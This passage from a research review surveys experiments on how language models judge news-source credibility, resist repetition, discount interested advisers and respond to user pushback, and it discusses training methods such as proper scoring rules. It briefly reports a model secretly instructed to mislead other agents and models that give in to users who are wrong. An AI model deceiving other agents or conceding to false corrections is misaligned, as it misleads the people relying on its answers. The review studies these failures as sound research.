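When models had to give a rating first, source discernment rose to 0.089, compared with about 0.03 overall. But the prompt also included an instruction to change answers "significantly" for highly reliable sources and "minimally" for less reliable ones, and this may have helped more than the rating did. Another prompt, which gave similar instructions and described the task as Bayesian updating, also improved source discernment, but it made models change their answers too much and abandon correct ones more often.

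Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, gave models only the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked how credible each was. Their 2025 revision covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, including GPT-4o. On the sites that all nine rated, the models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with each other but only 0.50 with those of human experts. The models probably learned about these outlets from much of the same text, so a user learns little by checking one model's opinion of an outlet against another's.

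Larger models more often declined to rate unfamiliar sites, while smaller ones made more errors. Five of the nine models misidentified aldf.com, which belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, as the website of the Animal Legal Defense Fund.

Models do better when they only have to pick out bad outlets. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) found that three models identified 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard, a rating company, considers unreliable. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) reports correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 between model and expert ratings of 47 American and German outlets. However, explanations from two of its three models occasionally mentioned the experts' website, so those models may have memorised the experts' ratings.

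### Do the ratings lean left?

Seven of the nine models that Yang and Menczer tested rated left-leaning American outlets more favorably than right-leaning ones, relative to experts' ratings. All nine leaned right when told they were Republicans. When they were told they were Independents, five showed no significant lean, and the ratings moved closer to the experts'.

Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that models may appear to lean left because they agree with experts, whose ratings of American outlets correlated at 0.72 with Democrats' ratings and −0.47 with Republicans'. That can't explain the lean Yang and Menczer found, because they had already subtracted the expert ratings.

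Models' apparent preference for left-leaning outlets might partly reflect a difference in scale. Experts rate left-leaning outlets higher on average, so a model that exaggerates the gap between good and bad outlets will seem to favour the left even if it ranks every outlet exactly as the experts do. Wenzel Neves and colleagues found that models' ratings were more spread out than the experts'.

### From trivia to news

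Learn2Discern may understate how well models judge news. It uses figures such as Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984, which few outlets have a reason to lie about and which a careless website could copy from the same World Bank table as a careful one. An outlet's general reliability may therefore be a poor guide to whether its figure is right. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that a source can be more credible on some subjects than others, but say that ratings by subject aren't available at scale. They also varied the outlet and the figure independently, so reliable outlets were no more likely to be right than unreliable ones, and a model could ignore the outlet without becoming less accurate.

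The outlet can matter a great deal when a model judges a report of a resignation. Suppose a report from a newspaper that vets its sources has a likelihood ratio of 4, and one from a website that prints any tip has a ratio of 1.5. If the prior is 20%, a model should give the resignation a probability of 50% after the first report and 27% after the second, so a model that treats the two outlets alike will get at least one of these probabilities wrong.

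Even for news, an outlet's overall rating is only a rough guide, as the merger rumours showed. A fairer test of how well models tell reliable sources from unreliable ones would use news stories whose outcomes are now known and score each outlet on its record with that kind of story.

### Governments, newspapers and strangers

Schuster and colleagues removed the influence of what models already know by inventing both the facts and the sources. Their 13 open models saw two tables about a fictional person, building or event that differed in one detail, such as a person's profession. Each table came from an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user. The model had to choose between the two versions, and the researchers measured how much its probabilities changed when they added the sources:

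source preference = probability of an answer with sources − probability of the same answer without sources

They averaged this over 7,440 pairs of tables, showing each pair in both orders because models often favour whichever answer comes first or second. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. When all the models' preferences were combined, governments ranked first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. The models also tended to prefer newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

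These preferences are much clearer than anything in Learn2Discern, probably because the models had no answer of their own and only the source separated two equally plausible claims. The sources also differed more, since a government agency and a stranger on social media are less alike than two news websites.

Most of these questions could not be answered, but when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave it a probability below 4%. Naming the sources made little difference for most models. A model that behaves this way with a contested story will pick a side when it should report that the matter is unsettled.

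A model's stated preferences among sources can also differ from its choices. The researchers asked each model which of two sources was more credible and compared the answer with its choices between tables. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model significantly preferred one kind of source when asked and the other when choosing. Someone who wants to know how a chatbot weighs sources should therefore test it on conflicting reports as well as ask it.

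### When the government is a party to the dispute

Trusting the government made sense in this experiment. The invented agencies had names such as "Civil Registry", and a civil registry is a good authority on birth dates because it keeps the records and has no reason to falsify them.

In contested news, the government is often one of the parties, as the minister's office is in the resignation story. If the office would have denied the story whether or not it was true, the probability that the minister is resigning should stay at 50%. A model might trust the office because its name contains the word "minister", and so treat the denial as four times as likely if the minister is staying. It would then cut the probability to 20%.

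The same habit would have misled a model about the aluminium tubes, where the US government was wrong, and about the secret prisons, which the host governments denied. These cases show that an official source with access to the facts can also have a strong reason to misreport them, though two famous cases don't show that governments are usually wrong. Schuster and colleagues warn that interest groups can capture institutions, and that no ranking of sources is right in every context.

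When a government body makes a claim, a model should ask what that body would have said if the claim were false. A statistics office that publishes bad unemployment figures deserves more trust than a minister's spokesman who denies a scandal, though a ranking by source type puts them on the same level. Experiments test part of this ability by checking whether models notice a speaker's motives.

### Why repetition can beat authority

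The preference for governments disappeared when a social media user's claim appeared twice. Schuster and colleagues tried three ways of strengthening the social media side against a single government table, and measured how far each one shifted the models' average preference:

| Support for the social media claim | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 |
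| Two users named above one table | 6.2 |
| One user, with the table shown twice | 30.0 |

The models gave almost as much weight to the repeated user as to the two users with separate tables, and very little to two users who shared a table. The weight seems to have depended more on the number of copies of the text than on the number of sources.

This is a serious weakness in a chatbot that searches the web. If four websites reprint the newspaper's resignation story, the search may return five nearly identical passages, and the model may treat them as five separate reports. Someone could also exploit this to spread a false story by posting it on many pages.

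Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore "simple repetition" helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, which means that they trained it further for this purpose. They kept a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher and trained a student copy to minimise this quantity:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

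D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. The first term keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the original model's. The second term has four times the weight, and it trains the student to answer a prompt that repeats one table the way the teacher answers the same prompt without the repeat. The training doesn't require labels for the correct answers.

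The training examples used only newspapers and private individuals, but training also reduced the effect of repetition in tests with governments and social media users. In one test, the model chose between a government table and a repeated table with no source. Repetition shifted the original model's preference by 45.9 points and the trained model's by 9.6, a reduction of 79.2%. When nothing was repeated, the trained model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. In the test with social media users, training reduced the effect of repetition by 78.3%.

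These results come from one small model and combine the training with a prompt about credibility, so the training alone may achieve less. The method also preserves the teacher's preferences, including an excessive trust in governments. It made the model treat two users with separate tables more like two users who share a table, which is an improvement if one copied the other but a mistake if they are independent witnesses. Teaching a model to distinguish these cases would require examples of both, labelled with where each report came from.

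### The outlet's name and the attribution line

Outlet names strongly affect how models choose between articles, although they hardly affected the answers in Learn2Discern. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different outlets, asking which had the higher journalistic standards. Many models, especially the larger ones, consistently favoured certain outlets, and those with strong preferences mostly agreed with each other. Telling the models to disregard the source had little effect.

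The preferences also depended on how the outlet's name was written. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% of the time under its social media handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit a model's reliance on names by imitating the name of a trusted outlet.

*Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) tested image-reading models on screenshots of news articles. Each article came in a well-sourced version and a sensational one that relied on phrases such as "sources say". Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the model studied most closely, judged the sensational versions credible when they appeared under a respected name such as Reuters, and rejected the well-sourced versions when they appeared under a tabloid's name. The outlet's name had about 1.8 times as much effect as the quality of the sourcing.

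However, the model was asked, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" One careful article doesn't make the National Enquirer a trustworthy source, so a sensible reader might also give more weight to the name. The model could tell well-sourced articles from badly sourced ones when asked whether they cited specific sources or records. When told to judge only the evidence, it almost stopped favouring the respected outlets, unlike the models in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

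Liao and Cao also varied the attribution line. One version of an article cited a named expert who had reviewed public records, and the other cited "a person familiar with the matter". In all seven models they tested, the effect on the credibility judgement was at most 16% as large as the effect of the article's overall sourcing, and it was not statistically significant.

This result doesn't show what the models would do if asked whether the claim was true. The first attribution is much stronger, but the question was again about the news source, and one sentence is weak evidence about a whole outlet. A direct test would keep the outlet and the claim the same, change "a government official" to "an official who has read the minister's resignation letter", and ask for the probability that the minister will resign.

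Some evidence suggests that models consider whether a source suits its subject. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) repeated, with language models, an experiment in which people rated profound-sounding nonsense attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. People had found the scientist more credible, but most models favored the spiritual leader. The models rated him less credible when he used the vocabulary of physics instead of New Age language. Khan and colleagues similarly found that models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers but 19% of the time for computer vision papers. The effect was weaker for news outlets, perhaps because most of them cover many subjects.

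### Newer models

None of these experiments on news outlets used a model released since mid-2026. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, but on shopping, hotels and academic papers. The models searched the web and chose from the results, and the researchers compared items that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position.

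All 12 models favoured some websites over others. Most preferred Booking.com, for example, and half avoided Expedia. When a model chose only one of two items, it typically chose the worse one 68% of the time if that item came from a site it preferred and the better one came from a site it avoided. When the sites were swapped, this fell to 2%. Within the Qwen and Llama families, the newer models had the stronger preferences.

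A wrong choice of hotel is easier to define than a wrong choice of report, so these figures don't apply directly to news. But a chatbot that looks up the resignation also has to choose among search results, and a preference for certain sites could leave the denial, or the only independent report, out of its answer. Song and colleagues found that models relied more on a site's name when an item's description left out information, and less when the researchers supplied that information. If the same is true of news, a model will rely most on the outlet's reputation when the attribution line is vague, and a newspaper that explains how its official knows about the resignation would give the model a better basis for judging the report.

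## Do language models discount interested sources?

Even a reputable newspaper may quote an official who wants a minister removed. Wu and colleagues ran three experiments on models' motivational vigilance, or how well they adjust for such motives. The first tested whether models treat deliberate advice differently from information they come across by accident.

### Advice and spied answers

Two players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate the difference between the two counts. Player 1 gets easy pictures, and Player 2 gets hard ones with the same answers. After guessing, Player 2 sees a number from Player 1 and may revise the guess. The number is either advice Player 1 chose to send or Player 1's real answer, which Player 2 has "spied". In some games the players share a reward, and in others they compete for it.

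GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved less towards Player 1's advice than towards Player 1's spied answers, as people do. They also moved less when the players were competing, and competition affected them more than it affects people. But when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, they relied more on both advice and spied answers. In three of four cases they moved over 60% of the way to Player 1's figure, whereas people moved 34% of the way for advice and 37% for spied answers.

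### Friends, strangers and bonuses

The second experiment reused the earlier study of paid advice about credit cards, houses and medicines. Each language model rated the recommended option for all 16 combinations of adviser and payment. In separate conversations, it rated how trustworthy each adviser was and how attractive each payment was. Wu and colleagues fed these ratings into the rational model of a vigilant listener and compared its predictions with the language model's judgements. A high correlation therefore means the language model used its own ratings consistently, whether or not those ratings were accurate.

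| Model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The first four are large models that answer without long reasoning, and all came close to human judgements. The three reasoning models (o3-mini, o1 and DeepSeek-R1) did worse. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the rational model was 0.79 when the adviser spoke to the model itself, but −0.14 when a user asked for help with a recommendation they had received, which is the usual role for a chatbot. These are early reasoning models, so the result may not hold for current ones.

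The experiment also made the motives easy to notice, because each model judged all 16 advisers in one conversation where only the relationship and the payment changed. Someone who asks about the resignation story, however, gives the chatbot one official and nobody to compare them with.

### Sponsored videos

For the third experiment, Wu and colleagues took 300 passages from YouTube videos in which a channel promotes a sponsor's product. They removed the brand names so that models couldn't rely on training data about the products. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B then rated each product's quality, how much the channel gained from the deal, and how trustworthy the channel was.

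The correlations with the rational model fell to between −0.01 and 0.19 across 12 combinations of model and prompt. The researchers added a sentence asking the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives". This raised all 12 correlations, eight of them significantly. The largest rise was from −0.01 to 0.31, for GPT-4o, still far below its 0.91 in the second experiment.

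One reason for the drop is that the earlier scenarios stated little more than who was speaking and what they would earn, while in the videos the model had to pick out the motive from everything else the presenter said. Transcript length also mattered. With the added sentence, GPT-4o's correlation in one set-up was 0.39 for the shortest quarter of the transcripts and about zero for the longest quarter.

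The low correlations may also exaggerate the failure. Every passage was a paid advertisement, so the incentives probably varied less than bonuses that ranged from $0 to $1,000. A correlation shrinks when there is less variation. Wu and colleagues also suggest that the language models may have considered how competent the speaker seemed, which the rational model leaves out. A language model that did this sensibly could still score near zero.

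### From advertisements to news

These experiments didn't use news stories, so any conclusion about news is an inference. A news article resembles the transcripts more than it does the short scenarios, and it may be even harder to judge, because the models in the experiments knew which channel was speaking and that it had a sponsor, while the resignation story mentions only "a government official". A model would have to weigh who the official might be, as in the earlier example of the rival's ally and the civil servant. A reminder to consider incentives might prompt it to start, but the model still wouldn't know the official's faction. Without such details, it can apply only a general discount for hearsay, which *Hearsay or Fact?* found to be small.

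### Labels, hints and nationality

Models react to a source's motive when it is labeled. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a "Sponsored" tag made AI shopping agents less likely to choose a product. *Ads for Agents* (2026) notes the same effect in its review of earlier work, but adds that promotional wording, which has no such label, can also change what agents choose.

Hints about a source's motive seem to have much less effect. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) placed six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, in a workplace group chat where four sources disagreed about a figure, such as how many customers a start-up keeps. Some messages hinted at an interest, for example by mentioning that a company that praised the start-up "came in on the B", meaning it had invested in an earlier funding round. The researchers measured reliance on one analyst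 on a scale from 0 (the model follows the other sources) to 1 (it follows the analyst). When nobody agreed with the analyst, the hints changed reliance by 0.056, while a description of the analyst's method and statistics changed it by 0.445.

However, some of these hints weren't about conflicts of interest. In a version about disease rates, one hint was that the analyst's model had predicted the spring surge two weeks before official surveillance did. That is a good reason to trust the analyst more, so averaging it with real conflicts could hide a sensible discount for interested sources.

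With political sources, models may react to who the speaker is instead of what the speaker stands to gain. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes an experiment by Germani and Spitale in which four AI systems agreed less with policy statements attributed to "a person from China". One model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0%, and its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to share the Chinese government's position. But a speaker who departs from their government's position has less obvious reason to be insincere, so a vigilant listener might trust them more. However, the experiment measured agreement with opinions, and models might treat factual claims differently.

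Models also face interested speakers in games. In *Verification Required* (2026), one model tries to persuade another. The models that were best at persuading tended to be poor at judging other models' messages. When the rules made fabrication difficult, the persuading model left out unfavourable facts instead, as a source might with a strict editor.

### When an agent's adviser wants it to fail

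In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on tasks where a wrong choice would do damage. The models had to find a safe download among websites carrying viruses, pick the best deal from listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that safely fixed a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, had the right answer and sent them advice, under secret instructions either to help or to mislead.

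Without advice, the models succeeded about 71% of the time. These are their approximate success rates with advice, worked out from the reported averages:

| Protection | Misleading advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning that the advice may be manipulative | 49% | 76% |
| "Vigilance harness" | 67% | 74% |

The models could often recognise bad advice when asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the recommended action −0.47 on average when the advice was misleading and 0.54 when it was helpful. Pradhan and Goley likewise found that a model could recognise bad evidence but largely failed to discount it. Claude Opus 4.5 always spotted an impossibly precise retention figure when reviewing it alone, but in the group chat, impossible statistics swayed it almost as much as valid ones.

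The harness is a program that makes the model evaluate advice before acting on it. One query extracts the recommended action, a second rates that action without seeing the adviser's arguments, and a third asks the model what it would do unaided. The program keeps a trust score for the adviser, which starts at 0.5. If the advice differs from the model's own choice, the program follows it only when the trust score exceeds the model's usual success rate. With the researchers' settings, a positive first rating *v* changes the score to:

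trust = 0.5 + v² / 4

A model that usually succeeds 70% of the time would follow the recommended action on a single decision only if it rated that action above 0.89. The average rating for helpful advice, 0.54, raises trust only to 0.57. The harness therefore protects the model largely by making it ignore the adviser, which also removes most of the benefit of good advice. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge this loss and attribute it to the models already being fairly good at the tasks.

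The harness would probably help less with the resignation story, because a model can read a code change and judge whether it is safe, but an official's statement contains little that it can check.

### Doubting everyone is not vigilance

Suppose interested officials make 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and a model accepts 80 of the true ones and 40 of the false ones. After a stern warning about the officials' motives, it accepts only 50 true claims and 14 false ones. The model now accepts 26 fewer false claims, but it also rejects 30 more true ones.

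Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions, separates a model's ability to tell the two kinds of claim apart from its general readiness to accept claims:

sensitivity = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

bias = −½ × [z(share of true claims accepted) + z(share of false claims accepted)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 14% becomes −1.08. Sensitivity measures how well the model tells true claims from false ones, and a higher bias means it is more reluctant to accept any claim. In the example, sensitivity is about 1.1 before and after the warning, while bias rises from −0.3 to 0.5. The model has therefore become more sceptical but no better at recognising false claims. If it had still accepted 80 true claims but only 14 false ones, its sensitivity would have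 risen to 1.9.

In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) used these measures to study how seven models respond to users who dispute their answers. They chose questions that each model consistently got right or consistently got wrong. A simulated user then pushed for a different answer, which was correct only if the model had been wrong.

GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro gave in to wrong users at most 25% of the time and had sensitivities of 1.5 to 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models gave in to wrong users in over half of conversations and had sensitivities below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave in at least 96% of the time, whether the user was right or wrong. A test that counted only how often models accept valid corrections would have ranked Llama above both GPT-6 models.

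When users cited a textbook that the model couldn't consult, five of the seven models became more likely to give in, and four became worse at telling when the user was right. The books were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the real ones should have done better. A source who mentions a document but won't show it to the reporter may have a similar effect on a model.

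The researchers also told three of the models to change an answer only for an argument or fact that held up when rechecked. When users claimed authority, this cut Llama's concessions to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but its concessions to right users also fell, from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna conceded less often but got no better at telling right users from wrong ones, and the smallest Ministral model hardly changed. Only Llama's sensitivity improved, partly because it had initially agreed with nearly everyone.

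Because these users had no stated motive, the study doesn't measure how models discount interested sources, but the same two measures would work for claims from such sources. The questions that models got right may also have differed in difficulty from those they got wrong.

A model that is rarely misled may also be ignoring how reliable the source is. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed wrong answers to a source and told models how often that source was right. As the stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%, the rate at which the source misled models barely changed for a GPT model (7% to 10%) and a Qwen model (26% to 28%), but rose from 1% to 59% for a Gemma model. At 90%, the GPT model was misled least, but the Gemma model made the most use of the source's stated record. Because every suggested answer was wrong, the test can't show which model would have gained from trusting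 a good source.

Pradhan and Goley conclude that warning prompts produce "blanket skepticism", because models that relied less on impossible statistics also relied less on valid ones. But their figures show that some models were more selective. A checklist of the exact flaws to look for cut GPT-5.4's reliance on the analyst from 0.48 to 0.26 when the statistics were impossible, but only from 0.58 to 0.54 when they were valid. However, whoever wrote the checklist had to know the flaws in advance, and nobody tells a chatbot reading the resignation story what the official wants.

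## Training a model to weigh sources

A warning can make a model more sceptical, but it doesn't show the model which claims to doubt. Training might, because it can correct the model thousands of times based on how good each answer was. Researchers have scored models' forecasts against what later happened, had models imitate an ideal reasoner in an invented world, labelled text by the reliability of its source, and made models assess their sources before answering. They tested these methods on forecasts, flight recommendations, trivia and fact-checks, but no experiment tested claims from unnamed sources separately. Using the methods on stories like the minister's resignation is still a proposal.

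### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. Suppose a third of a large set of claims prove true, as with the merger rumours. A model that assigns every claim a probability of 100% has an error of 0 on the true claims and 1 on the rest, so it averages 0.667.

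| Answer | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 100% every time | 0.667 |
| 50% every time | 0.250 |
| 33% every time | 0.222 |
| 60% for one third of the claims, 20% for the rest | 0.187 |

The last row is a hypothetical case in which a cue, such as an attribution line that shows how the source knows the claim, appears in a third of the claims. Of these, 60% prove true, compared with 20% of the others. The average error is 0.24 in the first group and 0.16 in the second, or 0.187 overall.

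A model that answers 33% every time is already perfectly calibrated, so the whole improvement from 0.222 to 0.187 comes from discrimination. A training run that improves only calibration may therefore have taught the model nothing about sources.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. If a claim has probability *p* of being true and the model says *q*:

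expected squared error = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The model can't reduce the first term without better information, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. If the error weren't squared, the model could lower its average error by misreporting its estimate. For a claim with a one-in-three chance of being true, it would average an error of 0.444 by saying 33% and 0.333 by saying 0%.

Many training runs use a cruder reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which pays a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give both an answer and its confidence *q*, and used this reward:

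reward = c − (q − c)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that accurately states its chance of being right, *p*, scores p² on average, so it does best by choosing the likeliest answer and reporting that chance accurately. The logarithmic score is also a proper rule, but its penalties have no limit, so using it in this formula could favor a deliberately wrong answer over an honest one. An honest answer with 50% confidence would score −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0.

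The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 20,000 questions that each depend on two paragraphs, one or both of which were sometimes missing. After training with the cruder reward, the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. With the combined reward, the gap was 3 points and accuracy was almost the same (62% instead of 63%). On six other sets of questions, the gap was 40 points for the untrained model, 46 after training with the cruder reward, and 21 after training with the combined reward. That is a large improvement, but a reader still couldn't rely on the model's stated confidence on an unfamiliar kind of question.

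### Learning from claims that have since resolved

In reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question several times, and training makes its higher-scoring answers more likely. To train a forecasting model this way, researchers show it only news published before a certain date, ask for the probability of a later event, and score its answer against the outcome.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, began with 10,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket and later added 100,000 machine-generated ones. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a larger model on 5,120 questions generated from news. A third study from the same company, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), used 7,076 questions and compared five proper scoring rules. These are the models' Brier scores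 on questions held back from training:

| Test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| 293 from the forecasting site Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 |
| 500 generated from news | 0.243 | 0.198 |
| 965 generated from more recent news | 0.186 | 0.165 |

On the second and third tests, the untrained model did hardly better than always answering 50%, so much of the gain may have come from correcting poor confidence. The fourth test measured calibration and discrimination separately. Training with the Brier score cut the calibration error from 11 points to 6. Discrimination, the chance that the model gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't, rose only from 72% to 75%. The market's prices scored 0.151 on the Polymarket questions, much better than the trained model.

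These models have already processed news that cites unnamed sources. One sample question in the third study was whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire before March 2026. The model received summaries of ten articles, one of which cited "five people familiar with the talks". Another quoted an unnamed US official who said Ukraine had agreed to a peace deal. The official was an interested source because the US government had brokered the deal.

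But the score depends only on whether the two countries signed. A model could improve by learning that governments rarely sign ceasefires by a given date, without learning anything about officials. In a better exercise for weighing sources, the model would also judge whether Ukraine had agreed to the deal, and that answer would be scored separately.

Training can also push forecasts to extremes. A standard method divides each score by the spread of the scores for that question. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the model gives 70% on one attempt and 90% on another. The 90% answer scores better by 0.08 if the event happens and worse by 0.32 if it doesn't, so the 70% answer scores better on average. After the division, the gap between the two scores is the same size in both cases, so training favors the 90% answer, which scores better seven times out of ten.

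In the Polymarket experiments, a model trained this way put 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, some at exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, only 8% were that extreme, but the model sometimes wrote gibberish or switched to Chinese mid-sentence. Penalties for such output reduced the problem. Turtel and colleagues also used each question only once, because the model could memorize the outcome if it saw the question again.

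*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats forecasts near 0% or 100% as a likely sign that a model is no longer searching and reasoning properly. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise it. If the minister resigns, training reinforces whatever reasoning led to a high probability, even if the model reasoned only that the newspaper is famous.

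### Imitating an ideal reasoner

In an invented world, researchers can calculate the right estimate instead of waiting for one noisy outcome. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that Linlu Qiu and colleagues had trained to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. It has to work out from these choices how much the user cares about price, duration, departure time and number of stops.

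Qiu's team trained one copy of a model to imitate a program that applies Bayes' rule, and another to predict the user's actual choices. In later tests, the first copy matched the program's recommendation 84% of the time and the second 69%, where guessing would give 33%. When the first copy disagreed with the program, it tended to pick the program's second choice.

Training on the true answers probably did worse because early choices depend on preferences the model can't yet know, whereas the program's recommendations reflect only the evidence so far. The comparison also favours the first model, since it measures agreement with the program that model learned to imitate. But the models differ internally as well as in their final answers. The researchers found estimates of the user's preferences in both models' internal activity. When they copied these estimates from the first model into the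 second, the second agreed with the program more often, though still less than the first did.

The designers of a version for news would invent thousands of governments and officials and set each official's access, motive and honesty. They would then generate articles with attribution lines and calculate the correct probability for each claim. They could train the model directly on these probabilities, such as the 35% in the earlier example of the rival's ally and the civil servant. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that when the correct label is known, as in synthetic data, direct scoring reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning but avoids the noise of sampled answers.

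The model would also learn the designers' assumptions. If invented rivals lie 40% of the time, it may expect the same of real ones. Designers should therefore vary these rates widely and state them in the examples. The method is better for teaching a model how to combine evidence than how often officials lie.

A badly chosen reward could teach a model to follow unreliable sources. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave a small model hints from two artificial sources, one informative and one worthless, and rewarded it for following hints from either. The model learned to shift its answers substantially towards those of the worthless source, though less than towards those of the informative one.

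In the simplest theoretical case, such a reward multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by the same factor for every source. Suppose that factor is 4 and the claim's prior probability is 20%. After a source with a likelihood ratio of 4, the model's estimate would be 80% instead of the correct 50%, and after a worthless source it would be 50% instead of the correct 20%.

Robinson and colleagues suspect that training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers teaches the models a naive trust in others. In an experiment in Guo's paper, three small language models moved towards an answer when the user said that "my dog" thought it was right.

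Guo and colleagues also told two of these models how often a predictor was right. On a question with four options, a predictor with accuracy *r* whose errors are spread evenly has this likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = 3 × r / (1 − r)

An accuracy of 70% gives a ratio of 7, and 25%, which is no better than chance, gives a ratio of 1. A model should rule out the answer of a predictor that is never right, but both models moved towards the predictor's answer even when its stated accuracy was 25% or zero. Training on an invented world could correct this fault, because the right answer there follows from the stated track record.

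### Labelling sources in the text

Source names in training documents made no difference in the experiment by Slocum and colleagues, but a model may first need to learn that a source label predicts accuracy. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), using two random strings as labels. They replaced the names of famous people with aliases and trained a model on statements linking each alias to a person. Statements with the first label agreed with a set of questions and answers about the aliases, while statements with the second label contradicted that set.

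The researchers then trained the model on new statements about other aliases, without any questions to show which were right. It learned more from the statements with the reliable label. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it grew when the label had been more dependable. In one test, however, the model learned more from statements with a completely new label than from those with the reliable one, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to learn more from some sources, but it doesn't yet work well enough to build a news system on.

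Later work attached the labels to retrieved documents instead. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) gave the model a credibility level with each document, an approach it called credibility-aware generation. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) examined how models use such labels. The models read a claim and some evidence, with a trust label for each website, and gave a verdict, a confidence level and a decision on whether to search further. The researchers then swapped the "high" and "low" labels without changing the evidence.

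When sources were labeled less trustworthy, the models became less confident and asked for more searches, as they should. But swapping the labels also changed between 4% and 23% of the confident verdicts from Qwen3 models. Reinforcement learning on fact-checks raised this share from 10.5% to 15.0% in the larger model, although the reward did not depend on the labels. In the training data, every claim with a low-trust source had the verdict "refuted", so a model could predict the verdict on those claims from the label alone.

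Su and colleagues trained models on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the swapped ones, with the same correct verdict both times. This reduced the rate of changed verdicts from 8.9% to 7.8% in the smaller model and had no detectable effect in the larger one.

Their rule that a label should never affect the verdict doesn't suit claims from unnamed sources. One of their examples is the claim that ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, removed thousands of gang members. The only evidence is two figures from the agency's own website. When that site was labelled "low", the model changed its verdict from "supported" to "not enough information". They count this as an error, but a reader who distrusts the agency has no other evidence. They accept that a system could reasonably decline to judge in such cases. For a leak, the source's reliability is most of the evidence,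 and a model trained to give the same answer regardless of the label would learn to ignore the source.

### Assessing the source before the answer

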